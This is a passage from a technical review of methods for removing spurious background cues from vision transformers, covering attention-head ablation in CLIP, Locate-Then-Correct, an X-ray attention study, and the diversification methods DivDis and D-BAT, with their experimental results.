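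In the workshop poster for DiverseViT, Nicolicioiu and colleagues also state that they still need OOD information to select the heads after training. They propose replacing the labelled images with human feedback, rules that estimate OOD accuracy without labels, or objectives that adapt the model to unlabelled test images. The penalty cannot select the heads because it treats a digit head and a vehicle head the same way.

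No one seems to have independently replicated DiverseViT yet. The closest later experiment tests a different penalty. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small transformers to copy the attention maps of a pretrained model, then added a penalty that discourages the tokens within a head from all attending to the same places. He used four penalty strengths and three random seeds, and compared models of equal in-distribution accuracy on natural shifts such as sketches and renditions.

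The strongest penalty made the attention patterns clearly more varied, reducing their overlap by about half the difference between these models and normally fine-tuned ones. Robustness, which Ponnock measured as OOD accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy, changed by less than one point on average at every penalty strength and showed no trend. Three seeds are too few to rule out an effect of a few points. Ponnock concludes that the differences in robustness probably lie in the features the model computes and not in the visible attention pattern.

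This result is a reason not to judge diversity by attention maps, because whether two heads attend to the same patches doesn't determine whether they use the same cue. It does not refute DiverseViT, which compares the gradients of different heads and doesn't directly constrain where they attend. Another reason is that the transformers in Ponnock's experiment had to keep copying their teacher's attention while the penalty acted on it.

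Removing heads can also fail if several of them carry the same cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, switched off three heads that focused on text in the corners of chest X-rays, but this affected the images with this problem no more than the others. They attribute this to copies of the information elsewhere in the network.

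## Finding and removing the heads that carry a spurious cue

Standard training had already begun to separate digit heads from vehicle heads, and DiverseViT's penalty sharpened that division. Large pretrained transformers have more heads and have been trained on far more varied images, so they may already encode objects and backgrounds in separate heads. If so, a user could remove the background heads without further training. Most tests of this idea use CLIP because its text encoder can be used to describe what each head contributes.

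### A sum with one term per head

CLIP's representation of an image is the final class token of its vision transformer after a linear projection. Since every layer adds its output to the token, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could write the representation of image $I$ as

$$M(I) = c_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell .$$

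Here $c_{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the class token, $m_\ell$ is what the MLP in that layer adds, and $c_0$ is the token's starting value, all after the projection. The model also normalises the token at the end, but for any one image this rescales every term in the same way, so the result is still a sum of separate contributions.

CLIP classifies the image by comparing $M(I)$ with a text vector $t_y$ for each class $y$. The dot product distributes over sums, so head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds $\langle c_{\ell,h}, t_y\rangle$ to the score of class $y$, up to a scale factor shared by all classes.

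Suppose a picture shows a waterbird on land. A plumage head adds 0.3 more to the "waterbird" score than to the "landbird" score, a location head adds 0.5 less, and all other contributions cancel. The difference between the scores is −0.2, so CLIP answers "landbird". Mean-ablation replaces a head's contribution with its average over many images. If the location head's average contribution to the difference is zero, ablating it raises the difference to 0.3, and CLIP answers correctly. For the same bird on water, the location head adds 0.5 to the difference, so ablating it lowers the difference from 0.8 to 0.3. CLIP is still correct, but by a smaller margin.

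This replacement removes only the head's direct effect. Whatever later layers computed from the head's output remains in the sum.

Gandelsman and colleagues first measured which terms matter for ImageNet classification in three CLIP models trained on LAION images. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. Doing the same for all attention layers except the last four made little difference. That leaves 64 heads to examine in ViT-L/14, the middle-sized model.

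### Labelling heads with text

To find out what a head responds to, Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 short image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. Their algorithm, TextSpan, computes the dot product of each description with the head's contribution for each image in a large set. It picks the description whose dot products vary most from image to image. Then it subtracts that description's direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search. The chosen descriptions together cover most of the variation in the head's output.

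For one head in ViT-L/14, the first descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Another head's descriptions were of colours, a third's of numbers of objects, and a fourth's of places such as an urban park and a subway station. To test these descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output in the late layers that lay along its 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else in the model with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

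They then read the descriptions, marked the heads that dealt with locations, and mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions on Waterbirds. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
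| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The location heads clearly carried much of the background's influence in ViT-L/14. But in the control for the two smaller models, a lucky choice of ten heads produced 40% to 56% of the gain, so an improvement after removal is weak evidence that the removed heads carried the spurious cue. The largest model improved by only six points and still did worse than guessing on its worst group.

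Not every head had a recognisable role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may encode no coherent property, that the pool of descriptions may not have included a suitable one, or that some heads have a clear role only in combination with other heads.

### Models without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder to label their heads with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, therefore translated the components of other models into CLIP's representation space. Their procedure starts from a model's final output and works backwards through the recorded computation, splitting it wherever a step is linear. This yields a contribution $c_i$ for each attention head and MLP. It then trains a linear map $f_i$ for each component, without labels, by minimising

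$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\| f_i^{\top} f_i - I \big\|_F ,$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's representation of the same image. The first term makes the translated contributions add up to something that points in the same direction as CLIP's representation. The second keeps each map close to a rotation, so that a component that mainly encodes shape does not turn into one that mainly encodes texture in translation.

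Balasubramanian and colleagues found that one component may encode several features and one feature may need several components, so they scored every component for every feature instead of giving each component a single label. To score components for "location", they took the directions of words such as "beach", "forest" and "marsh", and measured how closely each component's contribution along these directions correlated with the whole model's.

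On Waterbirds, the researchers removed the ten components in each model that scored high for location and low for birds. They also rebuilt the dataset to exclude backgrounds that already contained a bird.

| Model | Pretraining | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captioned web images | 50.7% → 74.4% | 72.7% → 79.0% |
| DeiT | ImageNet labels | 73.3% → 81.5% | 87.4% → 91.3% |
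| Swin | ImageNet labels | 83.4% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 94.4% |
| MaxViT | ImageNet labels | 77.7% → 81.4% | 87.5% → 88.7% |
| DINO | ImageNet, no labels | 80.0% → 91.1% | 90.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv2 | larger collection, no labels | 96.7% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 98.6% |

All six models improved in both columns, so CLIP is not the only model with location components that can be removed without harming bird recognition. DINOv2, which had little left to correct, gained the least. In Swin and MaxViT, two larger designs with more complicated attention, individual components hardly responded to any one feature, and the gains were modest.

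In the same study, Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated layers one after another, starting from the last. The ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 quickly fell to zero. The accuracy of the models pretrained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after they had lost more than half their layers. These models apparently encode useful features several times over, which could also make a spurious feature harder to remove.

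### Locate-Then-Correct

Reading lists of descriptions takes time, and two readers may disagree about a head. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead compared the model's errors with its successes. They called their method Locate-Then-Correct, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Locate then Correct*.

The method first scores each head by how much it favours the predicted class $\hat y$ over the alternative $\bar y$:

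$$v_{\ell,h} = \langle c_{\ell,h}, t_{\hat y}\rangle - \langle c_{\ell,h}, t_{\bar y}\rangle .$$

For each image, the method picks the head with the highest score. It then calculates the share of images in a set for which each head contributed most to the prediction.

The second step uses only mismatched images, such as waterbirds on land, and separates those that CLIP gets wrong from those it gets right. The background in these images favours the wrong class, so wrong predictions probably come from heads that respond to the background, and right ones from heads that respond to the bird. Subtracting each head's share for right predictions from its share for wrong ones gives positive values for the spurious heads, and the reverse subtraction identifies the class heads.

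Suppose head A contributes most in 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones, head B in 10% and 60%, and head C in 30% of both. The differences are 50, −50 and 0 points. The method requires a difference larger than one divided by the number of heads that ever come first, here a third. Head A therefore counts as spurious, head B as a class head, and head C as neither. (The paper also writes this contrast in terms of the true class, which works only if one reverses the sign for wrong predictions.)

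The third step mean-ablates the spurious heads. The fourth strengthens the class heads. Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and turned each difference into a direction $u$ in CLIP's space by subtracting one text vector from the other. They then updated the output $c$ of every class head:

$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{\langle c, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}\,u .$$

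This doubles the part of the output that lies along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with $c = (3,4)$ and $u = (1,0)$, the result is $(6,4)$.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with each step also tested separately.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Heads chosen by TextSpan, removed | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
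| Spurious heads removed | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both steps | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both steps, no true group labels | 61.8% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from strengthening the class heads, which alone added 28 points in ViT-L/14, compared with seven from removal alone. When Yeo and colleagues applied the same text directions to the whole image representation instead of to the class heads, ViT-L/14 reached only 45.2% accuracy, so the choice of heads matters a lot. The random-head row supports this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removal, because strengthening the wrong heads could by itself cause the drop in accuracy.

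Yeo and colleagues used CLIP to predict the background of each image in place of true group labels. This worked slightly better than the true labels in the two larger models but was 11.5 points worse in the smallest. Someone still has to name the backgrounds, and the method needs correct bird labels to tell wrong predictions from right ones. It does not need many labels. Yeo and colleagues searched for heads using a set that contained 240 mismatched images, and in some models fewer than 50 were enough.

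Restricting the comparison to mismatched images can be essential. When Yeo and colleagues compared wrong and right predictions on all images, the method misclassified spurious heads as class heads in ViT-B/16, and worst-group accuracy fell to about 15%. One late head in that model contributed strongly to both wrong and right predictions. The contrast was much clearer in ViT-L/14, where the method identified one spurious head and two class heads.

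The results also vary with the setup. For ViT-L/14, removing the heads chosen by TextSpan gave 72.9% in the original paper and 61.8% here, perhaps because different people read the descriptions. The unmodified ViT-H/14 scored 37.2% in one paper and 50.3% in the other. Across three sets of text directions, Locate-Then-Correct averaged 66.7% in ViT-H/14, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The abstract reports a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy, but on Waterbirds the method led the best competing method that trains no parameters by 5.2, 1.3 and 10.6 points in the three models.

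Head correction also helps when combined with training. A small classifier trained on CLIP's features, with extra weight on the hard groups, reached 72.3% to 85.7% accuracy in the worst group. Correcting the heads as well raised this range to 86.4% to 89.6%. The gain was 14.1 points for the smallest model and 3.4 for the largest.

Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads from Waterbirds on CounterAnimal, where the background's role is disputed, and gained 0.2 to 1.1 points on the hard photographs. The method had a much larger effect on generated portraits of people at work. For the ten occupations with the largest accuracy gap between men and women, it reduced the gap from 74.0 to 10.0 points in ViT-B/16 and from 67.7 to 27.4 in ViT-H/14.

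Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the spurious heads represent the background itself. Removing them only slightly reduced CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds, whereas removing a different set of heads, chosen for their contribution to background recognition, reduced it much more. The spurious heads seem to link the background to a type of bird, while most of the information about the scene is elsewhere in the model. When the spurious cue was gender, the two sets of heads were the same.

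### Editing the image, or units smaller than a head

Editing the image can also reveal which heads are spurious. *CIGMA* (CVPR 2026) makes two edited versions of each image, one without the object and one without its surroundings. It compares all the model's output probabilities before and after each edit, using a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It uses these comparisons to rank the heads by whether they support the object or pass on background cues.

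The tests used InternVL2-26B and two versions of LLaVA, all large models that answer questions about images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, intervening on the heads raised accuracy by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points and reduced the method's measure of background reliance by 79.5% to 88.1%. The drop in background reliance is more relevant here, because the accuracy gains probably have other causes as well. The background of an ordinary photograph usually agrees with the label, so ignoring it should not by itself raise accuracy by 25 points. The method also requires knowing which part of the image is the object.

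A head may be too large a unit to remove if it carries both a useful and a spurious feature. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed smaller units. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct each of a network's internal vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents a single property. Their dictionary had 49,152 directions for vectors of 768 numbers. They selected the directions that were more active on images with the spurious feature than on images without it, then set their activations to zero in one layer at a time.

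Joseph and colleagues edited a CLIP ViT-B/32, using a strict rule that chose the edit for both average and worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the chosen edit was in layer 2 and raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to only 24.6%. Removing individual units of the original network did not help. When they allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% accuracy, the chosen edit was in layer 5 and worst-group accuracy reached 36.6%. On CelebA, with gender as the label and blond hair as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% under the strict rule and to 86.7% under the looser one.

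Edits in the last two layers left Waterbirds accuracy unchanged, although Gandelsman and colleagues successfully removed heads in those layers. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse feature such as a background is easiest to isolate in early layers, before it mixes with other features, and that a localised one such as hair colour separates in later layers. The two studies used different CLIP models, so the smaller gain may not be due to editing units finer than heads.

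The autoencoder did better on misleading text. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify the image as a tiger. Setting 495 dictionary entries to zero raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 points.

### The X-ray head

The main evidence against removing heads is Muhumuza and Kalenzi's October 2026 study of chest X-rays. They examined all 144 heads of a ViT-Base/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k while it processed 200 X-rays. On the first X-ray they looked at, one head in the eighth layer placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, which contained a text annotation in the corner. No other head exceeded 12.4%.

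On 123 of the 200 images, this head attended to the top-left corner more than twice as strongly as to the centre. To test whether the annotation was the cause, Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner with texture copied from its surroundings. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on the 123 images and stayed the same on the other 77. They found similar heads in two other transformers and the same behaviour on a second X-ray collection.

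They then removed the head from a classifier that someone else had fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. The predicted label changed at similar rates in the 123 images (4.9%) and the others (5.2%). A second classifier showed no selective effect either. Removing two further focused heads from the first classifier raised the rates to 9.8% and 11.7%.

According to Muhumuza and Kalenzi, either the annotation signal was too weak to matter or other parts of the network held copies of it. They argue that removing three heads rules out the first explanation, and conclude that removal is "structurally insufficient" as a remedy. But under either explanation, removing three heads would not affect the annotated images in particular, because the classifier either never used the annotations or could still use the copies elsewhere.

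Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured the painting experiment's effect on the head's attention but not on the classifier's predictions, so the experiment does not settle the question. Attention sets only how much each patch's value counts in a head's output. A head can attend strongly to a patch and still have almost no influence on the prediction if that value is small or if later layers do not use what the head adds. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) warns against treating raw attention as a faithful causal explanation of a decision, and another review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that only interventions can confirm.

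The models' training also gives reason to doubt that the classifiers used the annotations. The head came from a model pretrained on ordinary photographs and never trained to predict diagnoses. Its attention to the corner is therefore a general response to high contrast, which letters produce, and did not begin as a medical shortcut. The two classifiers were trained on other X-ray collections, so they may not have associated the markings on these 200 images with disease.

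Muhumuza and Kalenzi also fine-tuned the original model on 200 X-rays, and the head still attended to the corner in 121 of the 123 images. They take this as a sign that the shortcut was useful during training. But training would also leave the head largely unchanged if its output did not affect the loss.

Duplication is still plausible. Balasubramanian and colleagues found it in transformers pretrained on ImageNet, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi cite two earlier studies in which X-ray classifiers relied on hospital-specific traces. The sample is also so small that even a moderate selective effect could have gone unnoticed in the three-head experiment. A rough 95% interval runs from 11 percentage points fewer changed predictions on the 123 images to 7 points more.

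Painting out the annotations and checking whether the classifier's predictions change would separate the two explanations. If the predictions change, but removing the heads has no such effect, the signal must reach the output by another route. If the predictions stay the same, the classifier had no shortcut to remove. Until someone runs this test, the study mainly shows that strong attention to a suspicious patch is a poor reason to remove a head. The successful removals on Waterbirds instead chose heads by what they added to the image representation.

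### What else a removed head was doing

A head that carries a spurious cue for one task may be essential for another. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) scored CLIP heads by how well their TextSpan descriptions fit a single concept. For each head, ChatGPT proposed a concept for the top five descriptions, and three other language models judged which descriptions matched it. Between 17% and 33% of the late heads in six CLIP models scored five, which requires all three judges to accept every description.

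Switching off these heads cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 77.4% to 55.5% on ImageNet-R and from 49.9% to 25.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. Switching off the low-scoring heads lowered accuracy by less than three points on either set, but there were only four of them, compared with ten of the others. In a fairer control on three ordinary image collections, switching off an equal number of random heads also did much less damage. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 lost only about two points on ImageNet-A, which suggests that its features are more widely distributed.

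Removing only the location heads from ViT-B/16 reduced its accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1% at naming the country where a photograph was taken, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Location heads are also the ones to remove for Waterbirds.

The high-scoring heads also contributed to social bias. Madasu and colleagues searched a collection of portraits for 104 occupations and measured how far one group was over-represented among the top results. Removing these heads lowered the measure for race from 64.6 to 55.6 in OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Most of the other reductions were smaller, and the effect was less consistent than the paper suggests. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14 the measure for race rose slightly, and on a second collection the measure for gender in ViT-B/16 rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Still, the same heads often supported both accuracy and bias, so removing a whole head can reduce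 bias but also lower accuracy.

Some heads seem to be dispensable for reasons unrelated to any known spurious cue. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP model in turn and measured how well the model found the image that belonged to a caption. Suppressing the single most harmful head raised the average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%, and suppressing every head that had looked harmful on its own raised it to 82.5%. On separate test images, suppressing the same set of heads raised recall from 81.1% to 82.6%, so the gain was not just luck in the selection.

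Lin and colleagues then developed two automatic ways of choosing a set of heads from 1,000 image–caption pairs. On another retrieval benchmark, the chosen sets raised the share of queries whose first result was correct from 74.8% to about 77.5% for natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to about 14.5% for other kinds of image. A head that looks harmful on one distribution can evidently be useful on another. This is a serious problem for anyone who selects heads without examples of the shift, and it may also explain why removing random heads sometimes helped on Waterbirds.

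### How heads come to specialise

All heads in a layer have the same form and are trained on the same loss, so it is not obvious why gradient descent should divide features among them. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied this question in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, using a model simple enough to solve. Each input is a sequence of tokens in which one token carries a signal and the rest are noise. The signal is a mixture of several fixed directions, and the heads must learn to find the token that carries it. The layer averages its heads' outputs.

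When the tokens have many dimensions $D$, training goes through two phases. First, all heads align with the average direction of the signal, which takes a number of examples proportional to $D$. They then stay alike until small differences due to their random starting weights grow large enough to separate them, which takes on the order of $D \log D$ examples. After that, the heads learn the remaining directions in stages, generally the stronger ones first.

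Some heads never specialise usefully and add noise. Softmax weights always add up to one, so even a head with nothing to contribute passes on a mixture of tokens. Sagitova and colleagues show that their model performs better with attention functions that let a head switch off. This fits the finding that suppressing certain heads improves CLIP, though real heads also have learned output weights that can partly compensate for the noise.

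The first phase may explain why several heads carry the same cue. If every head starts by learning the most prominent signal, and that signal is the background, several heads may still partly depend on it after they diverge. However, the model has no spurious features, and no labels whose relation to the features could change under a distribution shift. It predicts that heads will divide the signal by the strength and variability of its parts, and this division may not separate the background from the bird.

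## Training models to disagree on unlabelled images

Attention heads may divide up the signal in an image without separating the bird from its background. A gradient penalty does not guarantee that separation either, because two models can have perpendicular gradients and still give the same answer for every photograph. A more direct approach is to compare the models' answers on images outside the training set in which the bird and the background suggest different classes. If every waterbird in training is on water, a picture of a waterbird in a forest is suitable, because a model that relies on the background will classify it differently from one that relies on the bird. The picture needs no label, since the aim at this stage is only to make the models disagree.

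Two methods from February 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, work this way, but they define disagreement differently.

### DivDis: independent predictions

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a single network whose last layer splits into several classifiers, usually two. The classifiers share all the earlier layers. Training minimises

$$\sum_i C_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i R_i .$$

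$C_i$ is the ordinary classification loss of classifier $i$ on the labelled images. The other two terms use only the unlabelled ones. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ of two classifiers:

$$I_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Mutual information compares how often each pair of labels occurs with how often it would occur if the two classifiers' labels were independent. Suppose one classifier labels four images water, water, land, land. If the other labels them water, land, water, land, each pair occurs once and the mutual information is zero. If the other gives the same label every time, or the opposite label every time, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Lee and colleagues want opposite labels to score as high as identical ones, because a classifier that always contradicts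 another relies on the same features.

A classifier that gave the same answer for every unlabelled image would also have zero mutual information with the others. The term $R_i$ discourages this by keeping each classifier's predicted class proportions close to expected ones, such as those in the training set. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, because the network processes both a labelled and an unlabelled batch.

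### D-BAT: opposite predictions

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first, $h_1$, gets standard training. The second, $h_2$, minimises the classification loss plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty, which for two classes is

$$A(h_1, h_2) = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

Here $p_1(0)$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0 for an unlabelled image, and the other terms are defined in the same way. If both models are 90% confident that a picture shows a waterbird, the bracket is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model is 90% confident of a landbird, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes the models to contradict each other on every unlabelled image. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats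 the class that one model predicts as one option and groups all the others as the alternative.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that training models to disagree on unlabelled data works in a simple case. Colour and shape each determine the label in training, and the first model uses only colour. If colour and shape always conflict in the unlabelled data, the best second model uses only shape.

A large network can also reduce the penalty without learning a new feature, by recognising images from the unlabelled set and reversing its answers on them. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this is a risk when the labelled and unlabelled sets are easy to tell apart. It is one reason they needed values of $\alpha$ from 1 down to 0.000001 in different experiments.

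They also criticise DivDis for treating two models that always contradict each other as not diverse at all. The two papers thus disagree about whether full contradiction is desirable.

### A square with two rules

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show that the answer depends on the unlabelled data. They describe these data by the spurious ratio $r$, the share of examples on which the spurious feature and the true label agree. At a ratio of 1 the two always agree, at 0.5 the spurious feature is uninformative, and at 0 the two always disagree.

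In their example, points lie in a square centred on zero. The true rule is that points in the right half are positive, and the spurious rule is that points in the lower half are positive. All training points come from the upper left quarter, where both rules give a negative label, or the lower right quarter, where both give a positive one. The first classifier has learned the spurious rule, and the second can be any straight line through the centre.

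At $r = 0$, the unlabelled points fill only the upper right and lower left quarters. D-BAT's second classifier must disagree with the first on all of them, so it labels the upper right positive and the lower left negative. Together with the training labels, this gives the true rule. DivDis requires the two classifiers' predictions to be independent, which here means disagreeing on half the unlabelled points. The second classifier's boundary therefore runs diagonally through the two quarters, and the classifier is correct on 75% of the square.

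At $r = 0.5$, the unlabelled points fill the whole square. The true rule contradicts the spurious one on exactly half of them, so DivDis finds the true rule. D-BAT still penalises the second classifier for agreeing with the first anywhere, including in the quarters that contain the training data. If the penalty is strong enough, the second classifier learns the reverse of the spurious rule, which misclassifies every training point and half of the square.

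Between these ratios, the angle of DivDis's boundary from the horizontal is

$$\beta(r) = 90^\circ - \arctan\frac{1-2r}{1-r},$$

which is 45° at $r = 0$, 56° at $r = 0.25$ and 90°, the correct angle, at $r = 0.5$. In experiments, D-BAT's boundary also turned gradually, away from the true rule as the ratio rose. (For this comparison, Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis's classifiers one after another, as D-BAT does.)

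### The same test on images

Benoit and colleagues then trained small convolutional networks on MNIST-CIFAR collages in which the digit and the vehicle always matched, and varied the ratio of matching collages to all collages in the unlabelled data. D-BAT again did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Away from these ratios, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Above 0.5 both methods got worse, and at 1 they were at chance, since the unlabelled collages contained no conflicts between the cues. Neither adjusting the penalty weight nor adding classifiers compensated for an unsuitable ratio.

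The effect was much weaker on CelebA portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as a perfectly correlated spurious feature. As the ratio rose from 0 to 0.5, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8% and DivDis's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but D-BAT was no better than DivDis even at its best ratio. At a ratio of 1, where no images conflict with the correlation, both dropped to about 74%, so having some conflicting images mattered far more on this dataset than having the right proportion of them.

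D-BAT can also work on balanced collages. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 73.3% accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR when the digits in the unlabelled collages were random, compared with 50.0% for standard training. When the unlabelled collages showed frogs, cats and other subjects instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT reached only 58.0%.

Users usually cannot calculate the spurious ratio, because they would need the true labels and knowledge of the spurious feature. Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting unlabelled images with a particular ratio. Both options require some of the outside information that unlabelled images were supposed to replace.

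### Why diversity alone is not enough

Even with suitable unlabelled images, a set of classifiers can be very diverse without including a good one. Take four shifted images and write a classifier's answers as a string of zeros and ones. Consider these eight strings:

0000, 0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100, 1001.

Any two of the eight strings agree in two positions or in none. If the true labels are 0000, each of the other seven classifiers is right on at most two of the four images, no better than guessing. For any other true labels, we can flip the same positions in all eight strings without changing how many positions any two of them agree in.

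Benoit and colleagues use the general form of this construction, a Hadamard code, to prove that for $n$ shifted images there can be $2n - 1$ classifiers that are each at most 50% accurate, with any two agreeing on at most half the images. For 4,096 images, that is 8,191 classifiers. All of them can fit the training labels, because a large neural network can represent any labelling.

The proof shows only that such classifiers exist. To study the ones that training finds, Benoit and colleagues took classifiers trained on Waterbirds with each method, trained two new networks on each classifier's labels, and measured how often the two agreed on other images. They agreed on 89% of images for D-BAT and 91% for DivDis, compared with 84% for the true labels and 55% for random ones. The classifiers had evidently learned regular rules that other networks could learn from examples. But the classifiers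 had no pretraining, and their worst-group accuracy was only 25.3% for D-BAT and 28.9% for DivDis, so the rules were mostly not about birds. Learning the right kind of rule therefore requires something besides the diversity loss.

### Transformers and their pretraining

Pretraining is one source of such a preference. Benoit and colleagues compared ten starting networks on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. For Office-Home, they trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on real-world photographs. All pretraining used ImageNet-1k.

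The table shows the four versions of ViT-B/16 and, for comparison, a ResNet-50. MAE and DINO both pretrain a network without labels, and MAE does this by teaching it to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. The D-BAT figures are for its second model, and the DivDis figures are for its best classifier.

| Waterbirds, worst group | Standard training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
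| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ViT, no pretraining | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |

| Office-Home, average | Standard training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, MAE | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ViT, no pretraining | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
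| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |

D-BAT improved all three pretrained transformers on both tasks, by 24 to 44 points on Waterbirds. DivDis lowered the accuracy of all three on Office-Home and of the label-pretrained one on Waterbirds. The unlabelled Waterbirds images are balanced, which should suit DivDis, so the spurious ratio does not explain these drops. With DINO on Office-Home, DivDis reached 10.3%, compared with 55.5% for standard training. A drop this large looks more like failed training than a wrong choice of feature. Benoit and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate for all the networks, which may not have suited some of them.

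The best network also differed between tasks. The label-pretrained transformer beat the second-best network by 15 to 17 points on Office-Home, whereas the ResNet-50 led on Waterbirds by 10 points with D-BAT and 21 with DivDis. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of the best network, since the MAE transformer scored highest on ImageNet after fine-tuning but did not come first in any of these comparisons.

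These rankings come from three training runs each, and results for the same method vary a lot between experiments. DivDis with a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 82.4% on completely correlated Waterbirds in the original paper, but 70.5% here. Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of the dataset and switched off the data augmentation that DivDis normally uses. They also did not test transformers pretrained on larger datasets, which Ghosal and colleagues found to be much more robust on ordinary Waterbirds.

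The best architecture can change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, which served as the true label. They added two spurious labellings, one especially easy for a vision transformer to learn and one especially easy for a ResNet-18, and trained only on images where all three labellings agreed. When the labelling easy for the transformer was always wrong on the unlabelled images and the one easy for the ResNet was uninformative, D-BAT reached 76.4% with the transformer and 58.1% with the ResNet. With the roles reversed, the transformer reached 68.1% and the ResNet 79.0%. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with its first on the unlabelled images, so the method works best when the rule the first model learned is wrong on those images.

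### More classifiers

Training more classifiers did not compensate for a less suitable network. On completely correlated Waterbirds, D-BAT's second model scored 57.2% using the transformer pretrained with labels, while its third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%. With a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, the best DivDis classifier scored 48.4% when five were trained and 49.4% when two were. DivDis did worse with as many as 64 classifiers, apparently because averaging the loss over so many pairs made it hard to minimise.

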